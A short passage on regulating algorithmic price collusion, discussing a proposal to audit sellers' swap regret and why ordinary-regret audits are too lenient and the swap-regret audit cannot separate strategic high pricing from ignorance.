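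Hartline's proposal to audit each seller's swap regret would catch the seller who draws prices at random, since that seller could earn more by responding to the learner's high price. An audit of ordinary regret would be too lenient. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that an opponent can manipulate sellers who satisfy only that weaker condition into charging high prices. But Hartline points out that the swap-regret audit can't distinguish a seller who commits to high prices as a strategy from one who charges too much out of ignorance, so the proposal defines competitive behaviour but not collusion.
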